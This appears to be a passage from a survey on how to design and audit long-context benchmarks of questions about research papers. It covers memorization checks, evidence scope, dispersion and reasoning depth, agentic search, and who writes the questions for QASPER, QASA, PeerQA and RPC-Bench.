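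Benchmark designers can check whether a model is answering from memory by comparing its scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) did this by asking models to judge whether claims from materials science papers were feasible, and found nearly identical scores for the two periods. *LongSocialBench* also found no systematic advantage for older material, but its old threads came from Stack Exchange and its new ones from Hacker News, so a difference in difficulty between the two sites could have hidden an effect. *Test of Time* (2025) describes a better design, which uses 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 consecutive months, with at least six months on either side of every model's cutoff. If scores drop at each model's own cutoff, memory is the likely cause. A drop in the same month for all models would suggest that the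 questions got harder.

One can also test directly what a model has memorized. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) prompted 21 models to recite the background section and reference list of each paper it used. The overlap with the real background sections was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low overlap was expected because nearly all of the papers were newer than the models' training data. The same test would be more informative on SciDQA.

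Memory can help a model even when it doesn't supply the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and things in documents with fictitious ones, and models did worse. But their wrong answers on the fictitious versions were rarely the correct answers for the originals. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about even when the model isn't reciting an answer, and a question-only test can't detect that. With papers, one can edit a number. Changing the baseline's accuracy at 40,000 examples in the invented paper to 73.6 makes the correct answer to question B 1.7, and a model that still answers 0.7 is not working from the text it was given.

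### Marked evidence and the cost of a long text

Comparing the marked evidence with the full text shows how much a model loses because it has to find the evidence first. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turned this comparison into a single number. Five models with 8 to 24 billion parameters answered the same questions with no evidence, with three retrieved passages, with the full text and with the marked evidence only. The share of the possible gain that a model recovers under one of these conditions is

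(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

where S is its score under that condition, S₀ its score with no evidence and S₁ its score with the marked evidence only. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.80 with the marked evidence, but one scores 0.10 without any evidence and the other 0.50. The first recovers 71% of the possible gain and the second 33%, although a leaderboard would show them as equals.

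Xia's test questions came from synthetic documents and from two sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, one of them HotpotQA. These are the F1 scores of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions of each kind:

| Questions | No evidence | Retrieved passages | Full text | Marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

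On the synthetic documents, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.53 with the full text, but it got nearly all the questions right when a keyword search had picked out three passages. The difficulty came from the length of the text, not from the reasoning required. In a larger version of the test, the share of the gain it recovered from the full text fell from 98% at 4,000 tokens to 15% at 32,000, while the share it recovered from retrieved passages stayed above 99%.

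On HotpotQA, the full text recovered 79% of the gain, while the retrieved passages recovered 52%. The three retrieved passages often left out a fact that the question needed. Stronger retrieval narrowed the gap, but the full text still did better. An advantage for the full text is the pattern to look for in a benchmark meant to require several pieces of evidence, though a single badly worded question can also produce it.

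The formula fails when the marked evidence gives no advantage. For Qwen3-14B, this happened in 10 of the 38 groups into which Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions. All ten consisted of comparison questions, on which the model scored 0.74 with no evidence and 0.70 with the marked evidence. A question that asks which of two things is older or larger names both candidate answers, so a guess is right about half the time. Benchmark designers like to use comparisons between papers as synthesis questions, so there is reason to run the question-only test on them separately.

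Annotators can leave out a neighbouring sentence that helps, so the score with marked evidence is not a true upper limit either. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.98 on the synthetic questions with retrieved passages and 0.90 with the marked evidence.

Xia did not test research papers, but the QASPER results of Dasigi and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation. On answers copied from the paper, LED-base scored 5.9 with the question alone, 31.0 with the full text and 54.2 with the marked evidence. The full text therefore gave it about 52% of the improvement that the marked evidence did, which suggests that much of QASPER's difficulty for that model was in finding the right paragraph. Current models are probably better at this, so the figure reflects the 2021 model as much as the benchmark.

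### Letting the model search

A test that uses three passages from one keyword search can underestimate how many questions text matching can answer. The search uses only the words of the question, so it fails if the paper uses different ones. A model that can run its own searches can try a synonym, read a few lines and search again. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared two kinds of search for such models on 116 questions about past chat conversations. Grep, a command that lists the lines containing a given word or pattern, led to more correct answers than search by embeddings. This result may not hold for other kinds of text, but it suggests that plain word matching becomes much more powerful when a model controls it.

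Belcak and colleagues used this kind of selective reading to question whether models need long contexts at all. They stored the documents as files and gave the model only the question, a list of the files and some commands. It could search with grep or read at most 8,000 characters at a time, and they instructed it to read no more than it needed. They also capped the context length. When the conversation approached the cap, the model summarized what mattered for the rest of the task and continued from the summary in a new conversation.

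Three of their seven benchmarks use realistic documents: *LongBench v2*, with 503 multiple-choice questions; Loong, with 1,600 questions; and AA-LCR, with 100 questions that people wrote about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens. The ranges in this table cover caps from 16,000 to 48,000 tokens:

| Benchmark and score | Claude Opus 4.5, baseline | Claude Opus 4.5, capped search | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, capped search |
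|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, % correct | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Loong, average score | 70.1 | 79.3–80.2 | 79.3 | 82.7–84.6 |
| Loong, % perfect answers | 38.9 | 52.6–53.7 | 44.4 | 51.9–53.0 |
| AA-LCR, % correct | 65.0 | 80.0–84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

On Loong, both models did better at every cap, when they searched the text themselves, than they did with the whole input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had designed Loong so that every document matters to the answer. In *Leave No Document Behind*, they took the poor results of systems that rely on retrieved passages as a sign that the benchmark reliably tests the use of long contexts. The newer results, from two years later, weaken that argument, because a retrieval system can do poorly on a benchmark that still requires only a small part of the text.

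It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from reading less. When given the whole input, Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 0.3 million tokens of output over the 1,600 Loong questions, or roughly 190 per question. When it searched, it produced between 3,300 and 4,200 per question. Some of those tokens were search commands, but searching also gave the model many more steps to work towards an answer, and this alone could have raised its score. A fair comparison would let the model write just as much before answering when it is given the whole input.

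The LongBench v2 results are consistent with that suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5's output and accuracy were about the same in both conditions. But the baseline was probably different too. The token counts show that the LongBench v2 baseline reread a growing conversation many times, as a searching model does, whereas the baseline on Loong and AA-LCR read the whole input once. The LongBench v2 row therefore seems to compare searching with and without a cap, and provides little evidence about reading the whole input. On AA-LCR, which has only 100 questions, the one-point gain for GPT 5.6 Sol is well within chance, but the gain of 15 to 19 points for Claude Opus 4.5 is not.

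One recorded run shows how little reading a question about papers can require. A Loong question asked which of three papers cite which others. Together the papers ran to about 138,000 characters, or some 35,000 tokens. The model searched two of them for "OpenMoE", a name from the title of the third, and found it in the reference list of one. After some further checks, it read the first 1,000 characters of that paper to confirm its title. A model can answer this question by searching for names and combining the results, without understanding what any of the papers found, even though the question spans three documents and appears to test how research papers relate to each other.

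In other recorded runs, the model used the same commands for questions that do require reasoning. In one, it had to translate a sentence into or out of Kalamang, a language few people speak, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, read 36 lines around the match and moved on to other parts of the grammar. The search found the rules, but the model still had to apply them. In another run, from AA-LCR, it had to rank industries by their number of consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting. Belcak and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs can't show how common each type is.

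Selective reading shows that a question needs little text, but the question may still need reasoning. Belcak and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They are interested in the cost of long contexts, and they say their results don't rule out tasks where a long context helps.

Nearly half of the answers on Loong were imperfect even when the models could search without limit. If the benchmark consisted only of lookups, two of the strongest models of their time should have done better. But the models may have missed some of the evidence, and on a question with a long list of correct items, one omission prevents a perfect score. The Loong results also combine financial reports, legal cases and papers in English and Chinese, so the average for papers alone could be quite different.

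For someone auditing a benchmark, the record of what the model searched for and opened may be more useful than the score. The auditor can use it to check whether any excerpt already contained the answer to each correctly answered question. For question A, one excerpt would contain the answer, so the question is a lookup. For question B, the record would show excerpts from the abstract, the method section and the appendix, but none would contain 0.7.

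## Specifying how much evidence and reasoning a question must need

Benchmark designers can avoid many lookup questions, rather than finding them later in an audit, by deciding in advance how much evidence a question must need, how far apart that evidence must be and how many steps must lead from it to the answer. Designers of long-context benchmarks used to specify little more than the length of the input. Goldman and colleagues objected in 2024 that length alone describes a task poorly, because it groups summarizing a book with searching a financial report for one number. They proposed also describing tasks by their scope and dispersion.

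Scope is the smallest amount of information that is enough to solve the task. Dispersion is the difficulty of finding that information. It is higher when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates its parts, and when the document states it in fewer places. Counting the syllables in the Wikipedia article on New York City has large scope, because it requires the whole article, but low dispersion if one regards counting as straightforward. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage has large scope and high dispersion.

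Goldman and colleagues then sorted existing benchmarks by their own judgement. They placed QASPER low in both scope and dispersion, and concluded that tasks high in both were rare. They deliberately gave no way to calculate either property, so a designer could use the terms to think about a question but not to check whether it met a requirement.

### Three formulas, applied to question B

Qin and colleagues supplied the calculation two years later. An annotator first marks the evidence as one or more stretches of tokens. If L is the length of the document, S the number of evidence tokens, and H the number of tokens from the start of the first stretch to the end of the last, then

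evidence scope = S / L

evidence dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and the last piece of evidence. It is 0 if the evidence is in one continuous stretch and close to 1 if there is evidence near both ends of the document.

To measure reasoning depth, the annotator draws the derivation of the answer as a graph. Each lookup or inference is a point, with arrows to the steps that use its result. Depth is the number of points on the longest path to the answer. "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" has a depth of 2, because the reader can look up the two release years in either order and then compare them. Asking about three films would add a lookup, but the depth would still be 2.

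In the invented paper, suppose that the evidence for question B is the paragraph of the abstract at tokens 101–200, a paragraph of the method section at tokens 3,001–3,120 and the appendix table at tokens 10,501–10,680. The evidence is 100 + 120 + 180 = 400 tokens out of 12,000, so scope is 3.3%. From the first evidence token to the last there are 10,580 tokens, of which 10,180 are not evidence. The whole paper has 11,600 tokens that are not evidence, so dispersion is 10,180 / 11,600, or 0.88. The longest path has three steps, which are finding the size of the reranker's training set, finding the matching row of the table and doing the subtraction, so depth is 3. Looking up the reranker's own accuracy doesn't depend on any other step, so it adds no depth.

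The same calculation for question A and for two other questions about the paper shows what each number can tell apart:

| Question | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: What accuracy does the reranker reach? | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |
| By how many points does the reranker raise accuracy? | 0.8% | 0 | 2 |
| On how many examples did the authors train it, and what accuracy did it reach? | 1.8% | 0.24 | 1 |
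| B: How much of the gain remains with equal training data? | 3.3% | 0.88 | 3 |

The question about training examples and accuracy needs more evidence than the one about the gain in points, but its depth is 1, so it is just two lookups.

A question's scope and dispersion can change even when the reasoning it needs does not, which a designer should know before setting thresholds. Adding 50,000 tokens of tables after the one that question B needs would lower its scope to 0.65% and its dispersion to 0.17, while adding them before that table would raise its dispersion to 0.98. It therefore makes sense to record the number of evidence tokens and the length of the paper along with the ratios. The dispersion formula also ignores the position of any evidence between the first and last pieces. Moving the method paragraph right next to the appendix table would leave dispersion at 0.88, although the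 reader would then have two places to find instead of three.

A worse problem is that the formula can increase a question's dispersion when a paper repeats the answer. Goldman and colleagues count repeated information as less dispersed, since the reader has more chances of finding it. Suppose an annotator marks the abstract as evidence for question A and also marks a sentence in the conclusion (tokens 9,001–9,040) that gives the same figure. The formula then gives question A a dispersion of 0.74 instead of 0. Papers repeat their main findings so often that annotators need a rule to mark only one copy.

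### How the three properties relate to models' scores

Qin and colleagues tested whether the three numbers correlate with difficulty on LURCH, a collection of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept English ones about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They excluded sources that mainly test the retrieval of single facts, and discarded questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the text. If a source had no marked evidence, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro select passages, which they then expanded to whole paragraphs or tables. They kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the evidence in all three attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash also drew the reasoning graphs from the question, the correct answer and the evidence.

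Even after this selection, evidence made up only 0.66% of the text for the median question, or about 680 tokens in a text of median length (103,000 tokens). About a third of the questions had a depth of 1.

Four models answered every question three times with the whole text in view: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Qin and colleagues then fitted the model

expected score = σ(s + m + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

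where s and m are constants for the source of the question and the model that answered it, the x's are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth on a common scale, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each β shows how the score changes with one property when the others stay the same. The table gives the predicted change, in percentage points, when a property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its source:

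| Property | All 17 sources | Nine sources where depth varies enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Context length | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −0.8 |

In eight of the sources, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same, so these sources contribute a change of zero, which pulls the average towards zero. Without them, depth has the largest estimate of the four. But the confidence intervals for scope, length and depth overlap substantially in both columns, so the order of those three is uncertain.

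Scores also fell more with length when the evidence was spread out. Between the shorter and longer texts of a source, they fell by 2.0 points for questions with high dispersion and 1.1 points for those with low dispersion. For questions with high and low scope, the drops were 1.6 and 0.8 points. The difference for depth was too uncertain to interpret.

These are associations, because nobody varied a question's scope or depth and measured the change in score. They are also small. Questions above their source's median in all three properties, but extreme in none, still averaged 76%, compared with 88% for questions above the median in none. Once the source, model and length are known, adding the three properties reduces the error in predicting scores by only 0.58%. The association with scope also did not hold for every model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.6 points higher on questions with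 more evidence.

Some of the measurements are also rough. The evidence sets contain whole paragraphs and are not minimal, so the measured scope is probably too high for many questions. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra also draw the graphs, its depth matched Gemini's in 65.6% of cases. Most disagreements were by one step, but these questions need so few steps that one can be the difference between looking up an answer and deriving it.

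The result for the lowest-scoring group, questions high in both dispersion and depth, depends heavily on one source. SciTrek, a benchmark of questions that require counting and comparing across scientific articles, supplied 62% of the questions in that group. Among questions with highly dispersed evidence, the deep ones scored 6.7 points below the shallow ones, but only 0.8 points below without SciTrek. Within SciTrek, the gap was 12.6 points. SciTrek is arguably the most relevant of the 17 sources for a benchmark over papers, but the gap could also come from some peculiarity of its questions.

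An earlier experiment gives better evidence that spacing itself matters. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, placed ten relevant items in an input of fixed length and moved them apart in 16 stages, from side by side to evenly spread. In two retrieval tasks, finding table rows and finding Wikipedia passages, models found fewer items as the distance grew, and most of the decline came in the early stages. In a programming task, scores fluctuated by 20 to 30% without a clear pattern. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 largely avoided the 7-billion-parameter version's tendency to overlook information in the middle of the input, but spacing affected it almost as much. The models are now two years old, and the inputs were lists whose items could be in any order, unlike the sections of a paper.

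### Why a question can need the whole text and no synthesis

A benchmark can try to guard against lookup questions by requiring a high scope. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *ETHIC*. They cut each text into chunks of up to 512 tokens and asked GPT-4o, one chunk at a time, whether a reader would need that chunk to answer the question. Information coverage is the share of chunks for which the answer was yes. ETHIC's tasks have a coverage of 91.0%, compared with 14.4% for Loong and 9.6% for LooGLE, another benchmark of questions about long documents.

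Coverage figures are higher than scope figures for the same question, because a chunk counts in full even if only one sentence of it matters. The invented paper has 24 such chunks. The evidence for question B touches four of them, since the method paragraph straddles a boundary, so the question's coverage would be 17%, compared with a scope of 3.3%. Judging chunks separately can also lead to omissions because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a chunk that matters only in connection with another may look unnecessary on its own.

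One of ETHIC's tasks is to list every character name in a book. Its coverage is 93.8%, but it requires many lookups rather than synthesis. Lee and colleagues could therefore produce the reference answers by having GPT-4o list the names in each chunk of up to 1,024 tokens, then merging the lists and removing duplicates. On single chunks from books, GPT-4o's lists agreed with human annotators' at an F1 of 96.5, but it scored 54.4 when it had to list the names in a whole book at once. The amount of text made the task hard for GPT-4o, but an analyst who saw only the low score might have attributed it to poor reasoning. A similar task for a paper would be to list every dataset mentioned in it.

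Measuring reasoning depth reveals how shallow tasks like this are, because the lookups are all independent and merging them adds at most one step. But depth can also make a task look easier than it is. Under LURCH's annotation rules, combining items counts as one step, whether there are three or three hundred. A designer who wants questions that compare a dozen results should therefore specify the number of items as well as the depth.

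*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler label, assigned in advance. It marks each of its 25 kinds of task as "full" if it requires integrating evidence from distant parts of the text, or "partial" if it relies on a local passage. Language models drafted the questions, and human annotators checked, selected and edited them until every kind of task, language and length had the same number. Models scored between 7.3 and 10.8 points lower on the "full" tasks. Those tasks include multi-hop questions and detecting contradictions, but also counting how often words occur, and also finding spelling errors, which one can do a page at a time. The "full" and "partial" tasks also differ in content and sometimes in how they are scored, so the gap does not isolate the effect of integration.

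### Difficulty that the three properties leave out

Two questions can have the same scope, dispersion and depth and still differ greatly in difficulty. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models lists of about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked them to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of cases. They then planted eight near misses, each a run of five strings with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 1% of cases when the near misses were scattered through the list, and in 98% when the same near misses were clustered around the correct run. The evidence was five neighbouring strings every time, so its dispersion stayed at 0 while the position of the near misses changed.

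The effect was much weaker in lists of words from real documents, where scattered near misses reduced Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 36%. The near-total failure on random strings is therefore not a reliable forecast for papers. Many of the failures also occurred because a model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens before it finished searching.

In another variant, Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so the same number of tokens held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4, this time with a much larger output limit, fell from 92% to 10%. Similarly, a paper with forty small tables may be harder to search than one with four large tables and the same number of tokens.

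They also compared asking for any run that meets a set of conditions with asking for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one matching run, so both questions had the same correct answer, but a model asked for all matching runs has to rule out every other run in the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%.

Annotators can easily overlook that the amount of evidence a question needs may depend on its answer. If the question is whether the reranker ever does worse than the baseline, one row of one table is enough evidence for "yes", but "no" requires every result in the paper. An annotator who marks only a typical table for "no" has greatly understated the scope. For any answer that contains "all", "none", "only" or "the highest", the marked evidence should include every place where an exception could be.

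### Turning the numbers into instructions for writers

Question designers need to specify the amount of evidence and the depth of reasoning separately, because requiring more of one does not ensure more of the other. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed reasoning graphs for about 6,800 question-answer pairs from seven long-context training datasets. The number of pieces of evidence and the depth of reasoning were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07. Questions on documents ten times as long used only about 40% more evidence. These are training data rather than benchmarks, and depth is measured by the steps written out in the answer, which may be fewer than a reader needs. Still, a designer who asks only for more evidence or longer papers has no reason to expect deeper questions.

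LongForge also does not count a step towards depth if it merely rewords its input. For example, "The authors used 40,000 examples, so the training set was of size 40,000" looks like reasoning but only restates the same fact. Under this rule, 486 of the pairs had a depth of 1 that would otherwise have had a depth of 3 or more.

A minimum depth still doesn't guarantee synthesis, because every step may be a lookup. In the invented paper, one could ask for the baseline's accuracy at the size of the reranker's training set. The reader has to find that size, 40,000, in the method section and then find the right row in the table, so the depth is 2. But the table states the answer, 74.6, so a model that can search twice will find it by matching. Qin and colleagues had their annotator models distinguish lookups from arithmetic, comparison, elimination and several kinds of inference. A designer can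 use these categories to require a last step that isn't a lookup and that uses results from at least two places.

For questions like B, the instructions to writers might then read as follows:

- The evidence comes from at least three sections, and dispersion is at least 0.5.
- Depth is at least 3, not counting steps that only reword something.
- The last step is a calculation, comparison or inference that uses results from at least two sections.
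- The writer records the location of each piece of evidence, the steps, and what each step depends on.

The thresholds are examples, and no study has established which values work best for papers. Question B meets all of these conditions. The question about the baseline's accuracy and the one about training examples and accuracy both fail all of them except the record. Lookup questions can have their own quota and instructions, which also makes them easy to score separately.

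The writer's record describes what a question was intended to need, but the finished question may need much less. For *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark over professional documents with a median length of 211 pages, a model proposed questions from several chapters or sections at once and listed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question. Human experts who then worked through the documents marked an average of 2.30. Some of the difference may arise because the automatic procedure worked with whole sections, whereas the experts looked for exact pages. But 27.4% of the questions in the final benchmark had all their evidence on a single page, even though the procedure had included a check meant to remove questions that one section could answer.

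A designer should therefore calculate scope, dispersion and depth from evidence that a second person has marked without seeing the writer's record. If that person can answer a question from the abstract alone, the designer should class the question as a lookup, even if the writer intended otherwise.

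## Choosing who writes the questions and what they have read

How much of a paper the question writers have read affects both how deep their questions can go and how easily a model can match them to a passage. Someone who has read only the abstract cannot follow an instruction to use evidence from three sections and end with a calculation. A writer who has read the whole paper can, but also knows the answers and the paper's wording, and may repeat that wording in the questions.

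A writer who has seen only the abstract of the invented paper might ask how large the training set was, which datasets the authors used, or whether the baseline had the same training data. The question about the baseline is a good sceptical one and close to question B, but the writer cannot know that a table in the appendix makes an exact answer possible. Questions about an unread paper also tend to fit almost any paper. The advantage is that the writer has never seen the sentence with the answer, so they cannot borrow its words.

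A writer with the full paper open could come up with question B. They could also turn the sentence about 40,000 training examples into "On how many examples did the authors train the reranker?" in less than a minute. If they have fifteen questions to write, they will probably often write them this way.

Existing benchmarks differ in how much of each paper the question writers had read. For QASPER, the writers saw only the title and abstract. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked the writers for *QASA* to read some or all of each paper. PeerQA and *RPC-Bench* take their questions from peer reviewers, who had read the paper to judge it.

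| Benchmark | What the question writers had read | Who supplied the answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (2021) | Title and abstract | Other practitioners in the field | 5,049 on 1,585 papers |
| QASA (2023) | Some or all of the paper | AI practitioners and some of the papers' authors | 1,798 |
| PeerQA (2025) | The submitted paper, as reviewers | The papers' authors | 579 on 208 papers |
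| *RPC-Bench* (2026) | The submitted paper, as reviewers | The papers' authors, in replies that models rewrote | 61,300 on 4,150 papers, with about 15,700 checked by people |

### Readers who have seen only the abstract

Dasigi and colleagues recruited 25 graduate students and freelancers in natural language processing (NLP) to write QASPER's questions. The writers could search for papers that interested them, and 94% of the abstracts they saw were new to them. Dasigi and colleagues told them to ask questions that the title and abstract did not answer but the rest of the paper probably would. A separate group of 51 people then read the papers, answered the questions and marked the smallest set of evidence needed for each answer.

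In a sample of 200 questions, a third could have been asked about most papers in the field, such as "What datasets do they use?" The other two-thirds applied only to the paper they were written about, so an abstract often gives writers enough to ask a specific question. But readers can still answer some specific questions by copying from the paper. For example, "What five dialogue attributes were analyzed?" makes sense for only one paper, and the answer is a list in the text.

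Answerers copied 51.8% of QASPER's answers word for word from the paper, wrote 24.2% in their own words, answered 13.9% with yes or no, and judged the remaining 10.2% of questions unanswerable. Among answers with only text as evidence, 55.5% had more than one paragraph marked. A copied answer can draw on several paragraphs because it can combine phrases from different places, such as the names of two datasets. Other questions require the reader to connect information, such as one about a paper's baselines that depends on a detail of the dataset in one section and the description of the baselines in another. The published percentages don't show how many questions require such connections.

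### Readers and authors who know the paper

Lee and colleagues considered most QASPER questions shallow and blamed this on how little the question writers had read. Before collecting their own questions, they had ten people think aloud while reading papers, and used the 127 questions that came up to define three levels of question. Surface questions check basic content. Testing questions ask for examples, quantities, meanings or comparisons. Deep questions ask about causes, purposes, procedures, or why something expected did not happen.

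In the main collection, 26 readers either read a whole paper or skimmed parts of it. Lee and colleagues asked them for a balanced mix of the three question levels, about 15 questions per paper, and at least one question for each subsection they read. Seventeen researchers also wrote testing and deep questions about their own papers. Deep questions made up 39.4% of the resulting set, but this share reflects the instructions rather than how often readers ask such questions unprompted.

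The answerers also recorded whether each answer had to be composed from several pieces of evidence, and 49.6% did. Deep questions account for 44.6% of the composed answers, testing questions for 29.0% and surface questions for 26.4%. Given how common each level is, about 56% of deep questions needed composing, compared with 48% of testing questions and 43% of surface questions. Answers to deep questions even used slightly fewer pieces of evidence on average than answers to surface questions (1.63 versus 1.73). So asking writers for "why" and "how" questions is a rather weak way to get synthesis, because researchers often explain in their papers why they did something, and then one sentence is enough to answer the question.

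The way the answerers found evidence may have lowered these figures. Lee and colleagues showed them the full paper together with the ten paragraphs that an embedding model ranked as most relevant to the question. The answerers judged each of the ten, and their instructions directed them to the rest of the paper only if none contained evidence. They could easily have missed a distant table that resembled the question in neither words nor meaning. Retrieval tests on QASA will also be easier than they should be, because a retrieval system helped to choose the evidence.

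Giving writers the full text does not ensure that they use it. According to Singh and colleagues, 30% of QASA's question-answer pairs come only from abstracts and introductions. Their audit also found high word overlap, but in QASA's answers, so this is only indirect evidence that the writers copied wording into the questions. LitSearch found that researchers reuse their own terminology in questions about their papers, which is better evidence of that risk. Comparing these benchmarks does not isolate the effect of what a writer has read, because they also differ in their papers, their instructions and the people they recruited.

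### Reviewers' questions

Peer reviewers have read the whole paper, so they know enough to ask specific questions. They usually ask because something is missing or unclear, so they seem unlikely to copy their wording from an answer in the paper. SciDQA also uses reviewers' questions. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, however, only about half of reviewers' questions took effort to answer.

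For PeerQA, Baumgärtner and colleagues extracted every sentence that ended in a question mark from reviews of papers in machine learning, NLP and a few other fields. A language model rewrote each question so that it made sense without the rest of the review. Manual filtering left 12,546 questions. The team then emailed the papers' authors and asked them to highlight the relevant text in the published version and write an answer. In a sample of 100 questions, 44% asked the authors to clarify the methods or data and 12% asked them to justify a decision. Many of the clarification questions can be answered by looking up the missing detail once the paper includes it.

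Some of the processing probably made the questions easier. When a reviewer asked two things in one sentence, the model split them into separate questions so that each would have its own evidence. This simplifies marking, but it can separate a fact from the follow-up question that depends on it.

A bigger problem is that the authors answered from the published paper, which they had already revised in response to the reviews. The more thoroughly they addressed the reviewers' questions in the revision, the more of those questions can be answered by looking up a sentence. Suppose a reviewer of the invented paper asks question B, and the authors work out the answer and add a sentence to the results: "With equal training data, the gain is 0.7 points." Answering from the submitted version required information from three sections and a subtraction, but a reader of the published paper can copy the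 answer. SciDQA limits this problem by mostly using submitted versions.

In PeerQA, 30% of questions have evidence in separate places. Paper authors highlighted any text relevant to the question, and Baumgärtner and colleagues warn that the separate passages may repeat each other or that one may be enough. They found no consistent difference in performance between questions with evidence in one place and questions with evidence in several. QASPER's answerers marked only a minimal set of evidence and preferred the earlier paragraph when several would do. QASPER's figure of 55.5% also includes questions with evidence in neighbouring paragraphs, which PeerQA counts as one place. The two percentages therefore can't show which benchmark needs more synthesis.

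### RPC-Bench and its nine question types

*RPC-Bench*, published in January 2026, uses reviews on a much larger scale. Its authors, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, criticize PeerQA for taking only sentences with a question mark, which they say leads mostly to requests for local clarification. They started instead from whole exchanges between reviewers and authors on OpenReview, a site that publishes reviews. GPT-4o split each exchange into pairs of one comment and one reply. Two other models rewrote the pairs as questions and answers, or as claims to judge true or false, and sorted them into nine types:

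| Type | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concept understanding | Terms, theory, the content of figures and formulas | 4.3% |
| Method disambiguation | Unclear details of the method | 8.9% |
| Method mechanics | How a component works or what it does | 9.9% |
| Motivation analysis | Why the authors chose a method | 6.3% |
| Method comparison | Differences from the baselines | 11.8% |
| Experimental exposition | Results, calculations, effects of changing an experiment | 13.1% |
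| Experimental setup | How the authors designed and ran an experiment | 6.8% |
| Experimental analysis | Reasons for a result and how far it generalizes | 14.1% |
| Claim verification | Whether a claim is true or false | 25.0% |

Four annotators with at least a master's degree, two writing and two reviewing, then went through the validation and test questions. They spent five to six minutes on each question and removed a further 8.9% because they were poor or couldn't be answered from the paper. The 45,651 training questions were not checked this way.

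Question B would count as experimental exposition, and "Why does the reranker help less on long questions?" as experimental analysis. But these types describe only a question's subject, and Chen and colleagues required every answer to be stated explicitly in the paper's final version. This requirement makes the answers verifiable but favours questions that text matching can answer. Taken literally, it would exclude question B, whose answer is not in the paper, unless the authors had added it during review. A "why" question remains in the benchmark if the authors wrote down the reason.

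On the questions with free-form answers, GPT-5 did best of the 28 models tested, scoring 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 60.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 58.5. GPT-5 was also one of the two LLM judges, which may have helped it. GPT-5's score fell to 57.1 when it received images of the pages instead of text. Models generally did better at explaining concepts and clarifying methods than at analysing experiments, perhaps because the analysis questions need more reasoning or depend more on figures and tables that are hard to read. All these models now have stronger successors, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard the benchmark is today.

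Chen and colleagues also report a score of 37.5 for GPT-5, which they obtained by multiplying 68.2 by the model's conciseness score, 54.9%. The lower score penalizes long answers and does not mean that GPT-5 understood only 37.5% of the material.

### Matching without shared words

If question writers who have seen only the abstract cannot borrow the answer's wording, keyword retrieval should struggle with their questions. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, BM25 ranks a correct passage first for only 22.7% of QASPER questions, which fits this prediction. A model that does well on QASPER by text matching must therefore match meaning as well as shared words.

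The 22.7% may exaggerate how hard the passages are to find within a paper. The study does not specify whether BM25 searched one paper or all of them, and its main index covers 1,508 papers. A keyword search of that index could not identify which paper "What datasets do they use?" refers to. Embedding searches, which did cover all the papers, found at most about 30% of the evidence in their top 50 results without a reranker. A model with the right paper in its context window doesn't have to identify the paper first.

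Dasigi and colleagues tested a keyword method inside single papers. TF-IDF, an older formula than BM25 that also gives rare words more weight, picked out the marked paragraphs with an F1 of 9.2, compared with 71.6 for people and 1.3 for choosing a paragraph at random. Shared words therefore help only a little on QASPER, however the later study ran BM25.

PeerQA's questions come from people who had read the whole paper, and they average 20.2 tokens, compared with 10.2 for QASPER's. BM25 found 64% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten when it searched the right paper. SPLADEv3, a retrieval model that adds related terms to the question and the passages, found 67%, so looking beyond the exact words helped very little here. Ten paragraphs is also a generous allowance, because it would be between a sixth and a half of a research paper, which Lee and colleagues describe as having some 20 to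 60 paragraphs. BM25's average reciprocal rank (a measure that gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on) was 0.43, so it ranked a relevant paragraph first for at most 43% of the questions.

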